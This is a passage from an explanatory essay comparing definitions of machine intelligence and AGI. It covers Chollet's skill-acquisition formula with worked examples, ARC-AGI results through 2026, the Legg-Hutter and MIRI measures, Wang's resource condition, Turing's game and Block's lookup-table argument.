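Deutsch's defenders can reply that this method ranks programs by their length and predictions, but a good explanation must do more than predict. Deutsch's test is that an explanation should be hard to vary, meaning that changing its details would spoil it. The Greek myth that a goddess's grief causes winter would work just as well with another god and another grievance. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains winter with little room for changes, and it also implies that the southern hemisphere has summer at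 the same time. Popper argued that scientists should not simply look for the most probable theory, because a bold theory that rules out more possibilities is less probable to begin with.

The arithmetic of the 16 concepts supports Deutsch's negative claim, because examples alone do not pick out a concept and something else has to supply the candidates. But it doesn't show that a machine trained on data can never come up with an explanation, since every working machine has an inductive bias and so relies on more than data. A neural network starts with random parameters, which amount to an arbitrary guess, and training repeatedly corrects them. Whether this counts as extraction or as conjecture and criticism is partly a question of words. The more substantial disagreement is about whether such corrections can reach genuinely new explanations. Benson-Tilsen has a similar doubt about whether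 language models originate concepts.

Someone who accepts Deutsch's negative claim can still define AI by concept extraction, because that definition doesn't specify where the candidate concepts came from. But a system that started with almost the right answer built in can then satisfy the definition as well as one that had to search a huge range of possibilities.

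## Intelligence defined as efficient learning of new tasks

A definition of intelligence can distinguish a system that had to find the answer from one that had it built in by taking account of what each started with. Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, proposed such a definition in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected that the field measured skill at particular tasks, such as board games, although developers can "buy" almost any level of skill. They can write knowledge into a program by hand, as Shannon did with the value of a queen, or supply more training data. A high score obtained either way is a poor guide to how the system would handle a task that nobody had prepared it for.

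Skill is better evidence of intelligence in people than in programs. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess well can usually learn many other things. A chess program, however, may have got its skill from its programmers. Chollet therefore thinks people are often right to deny that such a program is intelligent. In his view, the intelligence belonged to the researchers, who used it to make the program.

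### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account its priors, its experience and how hard it is to generalise to those tasks. He separates the intelligent system from the "skill program" it produces. A procedure that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and the frozen network it produces is a skill program, which has skill but no intelligence. A frozen language model could be either, because it is the product of training but can also learn in context.

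With slightly simplified symbols, the formula is

I = average over tasks T in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ],

where the sum Σ runs over possible courses of training C.

- The scope is the set of tasks that the system can learn and that matter to whoever is measuring. For each task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and ω is how much that success is worth. Someone measuring human-like intelligence would set ω to zero for tasks that have no place in human life.
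- p(C) is the probability of a particular course of training. The sum includes only courses that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that succeeds half the time loses about half its score.
- GD is generalisation difficulty, which measures how far the shortest program that handles the training cases perfectly would have to change to handle the test cases.
- P stands for priors, the share of the solution that is already in the system before training.
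- E stands for experience, the relevant and new information that the system receives during training.

Chollet measures the last three with Kolmogorov complexity. Let H(x | y) be the length of the shortest program that produces x when it is given y. If Sol is the shortest program that solves the task, Fit is the shortest one that handles the training cases perfectly, and S₀ is the system before training, then

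GD = H(Sol | Fit, S₀) / H(Sol)

P = [H(Sol) − H(Sol | S₀)] / H(Sol)

E = Σ [H(Sol | Sₜ) − H(Sol | Sₜ, dataₜ)] / H(Sol),

where the last sum adds up, step by step, how much each new piece of data could tell the system about the solution, given its state Sₜ at that point.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty (GD) with points on a line. The training data label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true", and one of the shortest rules that fits is "true if the number is above 0". The next point, −0.1, is labelled "true", so the rule fails. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labelled it correctly. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future takes information that was not needed in the past. The example explains why he gives no credit for tasks on which the simplest fit to the training data is already good enough, and where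 GD is therefore zero. It doesn't refute the general preference for short descriptions, because a different next point could have favoured the short rule.

### Ten examples or ten thousand

Suppose two systems learn the same task to the same level of skill, one from 10 examples and the other from 10,000. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that θ is 0.9, ω is 1, and each system has only one possible course of training. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Both systems start with 200 of those bits, so P is 0.2. GD is 0.4 for both.

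The fast learner gets 80 useful bits from each example and absorbs them all, which gives it the missing 800 bits. The slow learner also needs 800 bits but absorbs only 0.08 from each example. E includes all the useful information the examples offer, whether or not the system absorbs it. If each example offers the slow learner 40 new bits on average, 10,000 examples offer 400,000 bits, or 400 times the length of the solution.

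| | Fast learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 10 | 10,000 |
| Skill reached (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalisation difficulty (GD) | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.8 | 400 |
| θ × GD / (P + E) | 0.36 | 0.0009 |

The fast learner scores 400 times higher, not 1,000 times, because E counts information rather than examples. If most of the 10,000 examples had repeated things the slow learner already knew, they would have added nothing to E. A third system whose starting state already contained the whole solution would have a GD of zero, so it would score zero.

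These numbers are invented, and nobody could replace them with exact ones. GD, P and E all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general. Nor could anyone list every possible course of training with its probability, or average over an endless set of tasks. ω and θ can be given values, but these are chosen rather than measured. Chollet presents the formula as a guide for research and says explicitly that it is not the "one true" definition. For practical comparisons, he recommends giving systems with similar priors the same tasks and the same target skill level, then seeing which needs the least experience.

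### The ARC puzzles

Chollet designed a test based on this definition, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, 3.3 pairs on average, in which some rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker then receives a new first grid and has to construct the second, including working out its size. Every cell must be correct. The original rules allowed three attempts.

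One of Chollet's own examples asks for the completion of a symmetrical pattern. This is a much smaller puzzle of the same kind, in which letters stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

```
Example 1               Example 2               Test
R B . .    R B B R      . G . .    . G G .      Y . . .    ?
R . . .    R . . R      G . . .    G . . G      B Y . .
B . . .    B . . B      . G . .    . G G .      . B . .
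```

The rule is to reflect the left half onto the right, so the answer's rows are `Y . . Y`, `B Y Y B` and `. B B .`. The top row of the first example rules out another natural guess, copying the left half onto the right, because that would give `R B R B`.

To keep priors similar, the puzzles are meant to require only what developmental psychologists call core knowledge, the expectations about the world that people seem to be born with. These concern objects (which persist and move as wholes), agents with goals, small numbers, and basic geometry. The puzzles leave out letters, words and conventional symbols such as arrows. To limit experience, ARC gives every puzzle a different rule and keeps one set private. ARC is designed to hold P and E roughly constant, and it counts solved puzzles instead of calculating Chollet's formula. This works only if nobody has practised on something very similar.

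The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs the tests. In March 2025 it introduced a second version, ARC-AGI-2, with the same format but rules that take several steps to work out. People take about 300 seconds to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for one in the first version.

The third version, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains that players see a grid of 64 by 64 cells and get no instructions, so they must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a* actions, its score is (*h*/*a*)², with a limit on extra credit for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets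 1%. Later levels carry more weight because the first is often easy enough to pass by luck. This version comes closer to Chollet's definition than the earlier ones because it measures how much experience of a game a player needs as well as whether the player wins.

### Scores, people and costs

Two people tried the private puzzles of the first version and scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). For the second version, at least two members of the public solved each puzzle that the foundation kept. For the third, ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games in which at least two of them finished every level. The foundation describes this as humans solving 100% of the games, but that doesn't mean a typical person would. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out that the human and machine percentages are not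 on the same scale, since the machines' scores also depend on how few actions they take.

The table gives some of the main machine results. Competition entries and commercial models were tested on different private sets and under different conditions, so small differences between their scores mean little.

| Date | System | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Competition winner | about 20% | – | – |
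| 2024 | Best competition score | 53.5% | – | – |
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3, early version | 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times the computing | – | – |
| November 2025 | Competition winner | – | 24% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
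| December 2026 | Competition winners | – | 91.25% | 72.56% |

The winning program in 2020 searched through combinations of operations that its programmer had written by hand. The 2024 score came from test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters on each puzzle's examples before it answers. Models that had done well on the first version of the benchmark did worse on the second, as one post reported in its title, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

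By late 2026, leading models scored close to the maximum on all three versions of ARC-AGI. ARC Prize lists three models from November with scores above 97% on the third version: GPT-6.2, Gemini 4 Carbon (99.09%) and Claude Fable 5.2 (97.72%). Smaller models released that autumn often did well on the first two versions but stayed below 10% on the third. In the competition, whose results came out on 4 December, Yi-Chia Chen scored 91.25% on the second version. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that this won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that three other teams also passed 85% and that Tufa Labs won the contest on the third version.

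ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* limits competition entrants to $50 of computing for 120 puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the run in which the model scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The people who tested the games received $115 for a session of about nine games, or roughly $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they finished. Most of that paid for their time. The energy their brains used would have cost less than a tenth of a cent per game if bought as electricity.

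Astra used actions much more efficiently. With the same setup but a higher reasoning setting, it beat the median human on 96% of levels and took 51.7% fewer actions on average. Once a leading model had learned how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as a person, although the foundation had expected efficiency to distinguish people from machines even after machines could finish the games.

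### Does bought skill count?

Chollet's formula has no term for computation, though he mentions that efficiency in computing, time, energy and risk could be added. The early version of o3 that used 172 times as much computing therefore scores no lower under the formula for it, although most people would hesitate to call it more intelligent for using more computing. Version 3 counts only a model's moves in the game, not its internal reasoning. The foundation deals with the problem outside the definition by publishing costs beside scores.

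What a model learned in training counts as priors if S₀ is the trained model and as experience if S₀ is the untrained network. Either way, it lowers the score only to the extent that it is relevant to the task. Training on a library of history books barely lowers a model's score on grid puzzles, whereas practice on a million similar puzzles lowers it a great deal. Both models may solve 95% of the puzzles, so the percentage alone would not show this difference.

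The foundation suspects that something like the second case has happened. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this until the puzzles cover most of what the test might contain. *ARC-AGI-3*, which lists Chollet as the benchmark's designer, concludes that leading models were trained on enough ARC-like data, intentionally or not, to weaken the first two versions of the test. Its evidence includes a run in which Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC assigns those colours to those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC material, but not how much practice contributed to its score.

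A specialised system gives clearer evidence that a model can score well through practice. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with only 75 million parameters, trained only on ARC data. Training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on one graphics processor. It solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI, close to the early o3's lower score on a different set, but about 17% in the second version. The model can hardly be close to human intelligence in general, so a high score on the first version isn't enough to show that a system is.

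Chollet had already said something similar about much larger models. When o3's results appeared, he called them a surprising and important advance that showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked (quoted in Willison, 2024). A comment he made two weeks later implies that a low score on the first version is more informative than a high one. He said that passing it shows that a system has some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

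For the third version, the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics. It also tries to keep specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard. Before the launch, it had researchers build harnesses, the software that surrounds a model, for three public games. In a variant of one game, one of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that such harnesses are not a useful measure of progress towards AGI, because their success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to other games.

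General features that happen to help are harder to classify. In July 2026, the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup discarded a model's private reasoning after every move, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. OpenAI reported 38.3% when the model kept its reasoning and summarised older material instead of losing it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet responded that harnesses made for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair if the company reports them and their cost.

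The same issue came up with GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that preserved its reasoning. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people might look back on this model as the arrival of AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports objections that the higher score depended on proprietary software unavailable to rivals. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the earlier 7.8% should be compared with 62.7%, and calls even that increase enormous.

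These objections matter for ranking companies, but they seem weaker as reasons to deny that Astra learned the games. The adapter contains no advice about the games. It lets the model remember its earlier reasoning, as human players could. Without the adapter, a low score may reflect the model's forgetting more than its ability to learn.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that Astra has reached AGI, and says that a near-perfect score on the third version would not prove it. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they cover little of what people learn to do. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but not proof of AGI, and says the key unknown is how robust the model's abilities are. He also complains that little is known about how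 the system works. This is a particular problem for Chollet's definition, because nobody can even roughly estimate P without knowing what went into the training.

But the result shows more than memorisation. After the launch Chollet said that any rapid improvement on the third version would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score then rose from 0.5% to 99.9% in about six months. Within the test's narrow scope, and counting only experience of the games themselves, Astra learned more efficiently than the typical person who finished them. The foundation also chooses tasks that are easy for people and hard for current AI, so each new version will start with a large gap between the two, and how quickly that gap closes is better evidence of progress than its initial size.

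### Wang's shortage of knowledge and resources

Wang, whose scheme sorts definitions into five kinds, defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources. Adapting means using past experience to deal with a future that may differ from it. Insufficient knowledge and resources means that the system has limited computing power, that new tasks can arrive at any moment and with deadlines, and that the system must be open to situations for which it has no ready method.

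A doctor in an emergency department works under all three conditions. A computer that could search every possible chess game to the end would work under none of them, so it could play perfectly without intelligence in Wang's sense. Chollet divides success by the information that went into it, whereas Wang makes scarcity part of the definition of intelligence. Giving a system 172 times as much computing might raise its score, but for Wang it would also make the problem a less demanding test of intelligence. Wang's definition doesn't produce a number, however, and his later proposal to look at how fast a system's ability changes over time still requires someone to choose the problems.

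Several researchers think that success at tasks should count for more. In a 2020 reply, Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, defended John McCarthy's view that intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. Legg and Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, had objected to Wang's condition in 2007, arguing that it is either unnecessary or wrong. If every real system has limited resources, the definition need not mention them. And if someone built a vastly more powerful computer, they argued, it would be odd to deny that the machine was intelligent just because it had plenty of resources.

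Wang mentions the limits because he thinks they should shape the design. An engineer who assumes that the system will always have time to compute the best answer will build something different from an engineer who expects it to be interrupted and to meet unforeseen questions. His condition is therefore useful advice about what to build. Legg and Hutter's definition seems better for measuring what a finished machine can do, because a machine that achieves its goals everywhere is powerful whether or not it ever had to work with scarce resources.

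### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, want the field to replace AGI as its goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), which "can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we can do". SAI should also be able to learn useful things that no human can do.

Goldfeder and colleagues map existing definitions on two axes. One runs from "do", for systems that can already perform tasks, to "learn", for systems that can learn them. The other is about which tasks matter, from any task at all to human work with economic value. They also require a good definition to be feasible, consistent and possible to assess. The table shows where some well-known definitions fall on these axes and the main fault they find in each.

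| Definition | Do or learn | Tasks | Alleged fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: achieving goals in many environments | Do | Anything computable | Not feasible |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind: doing nearly any cognitive task humans can | Do | Human cognitive tasks | Not consistent |
| OpenAI: outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Do | Paid work | Not possible to assess |
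| Chollet: skill-acquisition efficiency | Learn | A chosen scope, in practice a human one | Not consistent |
| SAI | Learn | Anything important, including what humans cannot do | – |

The map is helpful because it separates whether a system can already do every job on a list from whether it can learn new ones, two questions that arguments about AGI often conflate. A system could have either ability without the other. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer "learn" partly because it suggests an obvious measurement, how quickly a system adapts to a new task. Anyone who tests for "do" has to keep adding tasks to the list.

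Their verdicts are less convincing. They call Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because of the no-free-lunch theorems, but those theorems concern averages over all conceivable problems, whereas Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight. They call Chollet's definition inconsistent because he speaks of "general" intelligence while admitting that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. This is only an objection to the word "general", since his formula refers to a stated scope and would be the same without the word.

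These verdicts rest on a larger claim that human intelligence is not general at all. Evolution fitted people for tasks that mattered to their survival, such as moving around and recognising things, and these feel easy. Chess feels hard. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the greatest player in history, but an ordinary computer can now play far better, so Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that he is good only by human standards and that humans are bad at chess. Bats and dolphins navigate by echoes far better than people can. On this view, people think their own intelligence is general because they don't notice the tasks they cannot do. Chollet gives a similar example: people are good at packing flat shapes together, worse at packing solid ones, and helpless in four dimensions.

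Hassabis and Elon Musk rejected this argument when LeCun's side made it in 2025. They said LeCun's side was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would mean doing well in every computable environment. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" and argued that they are general in the way a Turing machine is, because they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and within those limits can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

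Each side has chosen a standard that makes its conclusion easy to reach. With unlimited time and memory, a cheap laptop can also compute anything computable, so that kind of generality doesn't distinguish a person from Shannon's chess program running on a suitable machine. Hassabis needs the stronger claim that people could learn all these things, and the Turing machine comparison doesn't establish it. On the other side, nearly all possible functions are patternless tables too long for anything in the universe to store. People aren't unusual in failing to handle them, and SAI would not be general by that standard either.

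People can learn a wider range of things than other animals and most machines so far. These include chess, surgery and quantum mechanics, for which evolution can hardly have prepared them. Breadth of learning is a matter of degree, and measuring it requires choosing a set of tasks. SAI also requires this choice, because somebody must decide what counts as "anything important". Chollet's formula makes the choice explicit as the values of ω, while Goldfeder and colleagues specify it only with the word "important".

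## How these definitions differ from behavioural ones

Under behavioural definitions, the "do" side of Goldfeder and colleagues' map, a system counts as intelligent because of what it achieves, regardless of how. These definitions are older than the functional ones and more common in public arguments about AGI. Under several of them, learning also counts towards intelligence, so the contrast is less clear than it appears on the map.

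### Turing's imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine in other rooms and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing right after five minutes.

Turing claimed less for his imitation game than a definition of intelligence, though people often call it one. He accepted that a machine might think so differently from us that it would lose the game, but said this need not trouble anyone whose machine could win. He therefore treated winning as sufficient for thinking but not necessary. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after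 the title.

Even as a sufficient test, the game depends on how gullible the judge is. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) uses this program to argue that whether a machine thinks can't depend on how easily people are fooled. Judges can also be too strict, and reject an intelligent machine because its style reveals that it is a machine.

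### Goals, environments and resources

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, removed the judge. They wanted a single measure for people, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots, so they looked for what experts' informal definitions of intelligence had in common, and settled on the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Nobody can explain a goal to a rat, so experimenters guide it with food. Legg and Hutter do the same with numerical rewards. Their formula is

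Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all environments μ that a computer could simulate and that pay a total reward of at most 1.

- π is the agent, described as a rule for choosing each action from everything that has happened so far.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, so simple environments count for more.

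The formula has no term for learning, but agents that learn score higher. Suppose an environment has two buttons and lasts for 100 presses. In one version, the left button gives a reward of 0.01 per press and the right gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. If each version takes 10 bits to describe, its weight is 1/1,024. An agent that always presses left earns 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, which adds 1/1,024 to its score. An agent that tries left and switches if nothing happens earns 1 and 0.99, which adds almost twice as much. No agent knows beforehand which environment it will face, so only an agent that learns can do well across all of them.

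Nobody can calculate Υ or Chollet's formula exactly. Easwaran objects that an agent with the highest possible Υ score does best on average over problems drawn from one particular probability distribution, so someone who doubts that any distribution is objectively correct has little reason to call that agent universally intelligent.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, also takes into account the resources an agent uses. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* starts from Legg and Hutter's informal definition and calls the ability it describes "optimization power". It then argues that if two agents are equally good at getting what they want, the one that needs far fewer resources seems more intelligent. MIRI therefore divides optimisation power by the resources used, an idea that its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called efficient cross-domain optimisation.

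Yudkowsky's definition resembles Chollet's ratio, but it divides by resources of every kind rather than just information. The early o3 run that used 172 times as much computing would therefore lose most of its score under Yudkowsky's definition but none under Chollet's. MIRI admits that its definition is vague, but says that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars without agreeing on how to define them. It prefers performance to internal features because people usually care much more about whether an AI can replace workers or improve itself than about how it does so.

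### Levels, jobs and test batteries

*Levels of AGI*, a 2023 framework from Google DeepMind, grades performance and generality separately. Its levels run from "emerging", roughly the standard of an unskilled person, through "competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" to "superhuman". A competent AGI would perform at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The framework rated the leading language models of 2023 as emerging.

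Its designers graded capabilities instead of processes for a practical reason. According to *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), the designers thought researchers knew too little about the mechanisms inside many AI systems to build a test on them, but allowed that this might change. This reason concerns what anyone can currently measure and leaves open whether the process matters.

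OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson's similar test lists ordinary jobs and measures progress by the fraction that machines can do acceptably. *Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, objects that OpenAI's wording doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Aguilera Briones adds that a machine can displace a worker without matching the worker's mind, because it is cheap and easy to copy.

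For some years a lot of money depended on the word "AGI", because some of Microsoft's exclusive rights under its partnership with OpenAI were to last until AGI was reached. Aguilera Briones reports that at first OpenAI alone would decide when that had happened, that from October 2025 an independent panel had to verify the decision, and that from April 2026 the remaining payments no longer depended on any technical milestone. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, welcomed journalists to the AGI era that September and described AGI as now more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission.

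In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, give each a maximum of 10 points, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. A total of 100 counts as AGI. They leave economic measures out of the definition because the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.

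| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both models are now old, so the totals are a poor guide to the systems of late 2026. The division of points is more useful here, because the battery tests learning. A system earns the 10 points for memory storage if it can, for example, summarise the ending of a novel draft it saw yesterday. One of the reasoning points is for adaptation, tested with a card-sorting task in which the system must work out the rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". GPT-5 failed that too. Four more points are for induction, which is close to concept extraction,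 and GPT-5 got two of them.

A system that could store nothing new would score zero for that ability but might still score 90 in total. Hendrycks and colleagues say it would suffer from a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten scores with the total. A definition that requires lasting learning would exclude this system, whatever its other nine scores were.

Hendrycks and colleagues also warn about "capability contortions", such as giving a model an enormous input to make up for its missing memory. This is an odd complaint for a behavioural definition, because a model that uses a file of notes to say the next day how the novel ends has passed the test as written. Their behavioural answer is that these workarounds break down on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. But a longer test would catch that failure without anyone having to ask whether the model had the right kind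 of memory.

### Block's table

Block's paper contains the best-known argument that no behavioural definition can be right. He first repairs Turing's test as generously as he can. Intelligence, or at least the conversational sort, becomes the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks whatever. The word "capacity" covers a paralysed person and someone pretending to be stupid, and there is no judge to fool. The argument then goes as follows:

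1. If this definition is right, anything with the capacity is intelligent.
2. There are only finitely many conversations that people could type in an hour.
3. A large team with enough time could therefore, in principle, list every one in which the second party's replies are sensible.
4. A simple machine could use this list to reply sensibly to anything.
5. That machine would not be intelligent.
6. So the capacity is not enough for intelligence, and how a system produces its replies matters too.

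The machine in the fourth step looks up its replies. When someone types sentence A, it finds all the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the person answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To keep the replies consistent, the team could write down what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". He thinks the same method would work for a robot, because eyes and ears can register only limited detail, so the number of possible experiences in a given time is also finite.

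One objection is that nobody could build the table. Even with only one stored reply to each remark, it would have to branch with every word the other person might type. With only ten choices for each word, 80 words allow 10^80 different openings, about the number of atoms in the observable universe, and an hour of typing can run to thousands of words. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also writing on Daily Nous, agrees that this is true but considers it irrelevant, because the table is meant to show that unintelligent behaviour of the right kind is conceivable.

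Maudlin's answer works if the dispute is about what the word "intelligence" means, but it has less force against a working definition. Someone who uses conversation to test machines that people can build will never encounter the table, so misclassifying it would not affect their results. Yudkowsky's version would exclude the table anyway because of the resources it would need. Size does matter when the question is how a real system works. Chinchilla's 140 gigabytes of parameters could not hold a table of whole conversations, so the model must produce its replies in some other way.

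Another objection is that every machine takes intelligence to make, so by Block's reasoning every machine's intelligence would belong to its programmers. Block replies that a machine with its own mechanisms for learning and solving problems works out its own answers, just as children do although their parents raised them. If the table produces a clever pun, however, one of its programmers thought of exactly that pun. Block compares the table to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, so none of the brilliance in his play is his own. Chollet relies on the same distinction when he attributes a chess program's intelligence to the people who wrote it.

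*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his lookup-table machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. One possible flaw in that behaviour is that a machine whose table was finished last year could not discuss this week's events. Block had considered this case and pointed out that an intelligent castaway could not discuss them either.

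### Can the table learn?

The argument also applies to Mitchell's definition by learning, even though nothing in the table ever changes. Suppose someone gives the table five film reviews labelled with the made-up words "blick" and "dax", then asks for the label of a sixth. The list contains every conversation of this kind in which the replies are sensible, and a sensible reply to the sixth review is the right label. Before the five examples, its answer could have been right only by chance. Its performance has therefore improved with experience, which is Mitchell's criterion for learning.

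Wang's notation gives the same result, because the table is an F written out in full, with a reply for every possible history. If the table matched a real person's F closely enough, it would satisfy the formula for a principle definition. Block's robot could attend a month of lectures and pass the exam. A test of learning is still a test of behaviour over a longer time, and a big enough table can pass it.

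Some functional definitions do exclude the table, because they depend on more than improvement. The table scores zero under Chollet's formula because it contained every answer from the start, which leaves nothing to generalise. It also fails Wang's condition that an intelligent system must work with insufficient knowledge, and Benson-Tilsen's requirement that a mind should originate its concepts. Each of these judgements depends on what the system started with or where its answers came from, which no examiner could learn from the conversation alone. A learning definition therefore avoids Block's argument only by losing the convenience of behavioural definitions, which anyone can apply from outside.

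Block's argument also does not show that intelligence requires learning. He says the lookup table lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which perhaps has something to do with abstract principles of problem solving and learning, and he wishes he could say more. Shannon's chess program never learns, but it works out its moves instead of looking them up, so someone could accept everything Block says and still count the program as intelligent.

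Real systems can become more like a lookup table by practising on near copies of a test. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend detecting this by rephrasing the questions or using similar but distinct ones. Like ARC's private puzzles, these checks are meant to make a system's behaviour better evidence of the process behind it.

### One claim, several verdicts

Whether a machine counts as AGI depends on which of these definitions is used. Aguilera Briones tested the claim that recent systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many tasks. The claim passed under one definition and failed or got no verdict under the others. Part of the reason is that Hendrycks and colleagues also compare systems with a well-educated adult, but require a match across all ten abilities rather than many tasks. GPT-5 does not meet that requirement because it scored zero for memory storage. *Levels of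 AGI* had rated the systems it covered as only emerging, and the best competition entry on the second version of ARC-AGI had scored 24%.

A defender of the claim can say that the stricter definitions set a silly standard, because employers don't pay adults to solve novel puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this is legitimate, but it is an argument for choosing one definition over another, and its proponents should make it openly.

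Part of this evidence is now out of date. Alberto reported in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 had passed 90% on the second version of ARC-AGI by July 2026. He also suggested that, on the current trend, models would max out the third version by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra did so in September. Anyone who wants to deny on Chollet's grounds that Astra is AGI can no longer cite a low score and needs another reason, such as the narrowness of the games.

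Verdicts on Astra are still as divided as before. It is superhuman by most people's standards on selected hard tasks, and Live Science lists a score of 98% on the hardest tier of a test of expert mathematics. But it ranked lower than GPT-5.6 had on a test of workplace tasks from 44 occupations, a problem for anyone applying OpenAI's own definition. Huxiu reports that in unfamiliar environments Astra invents its own notation to keep track of what it finds, then discards it and can't build on it in later tasks. This meets a definition of intelligence as picking up a new task quickly, but not one that requires lasting learning. Both definitions are functional, so choosing a functional definition doesn't by itself settle whether Astra is intelligent.

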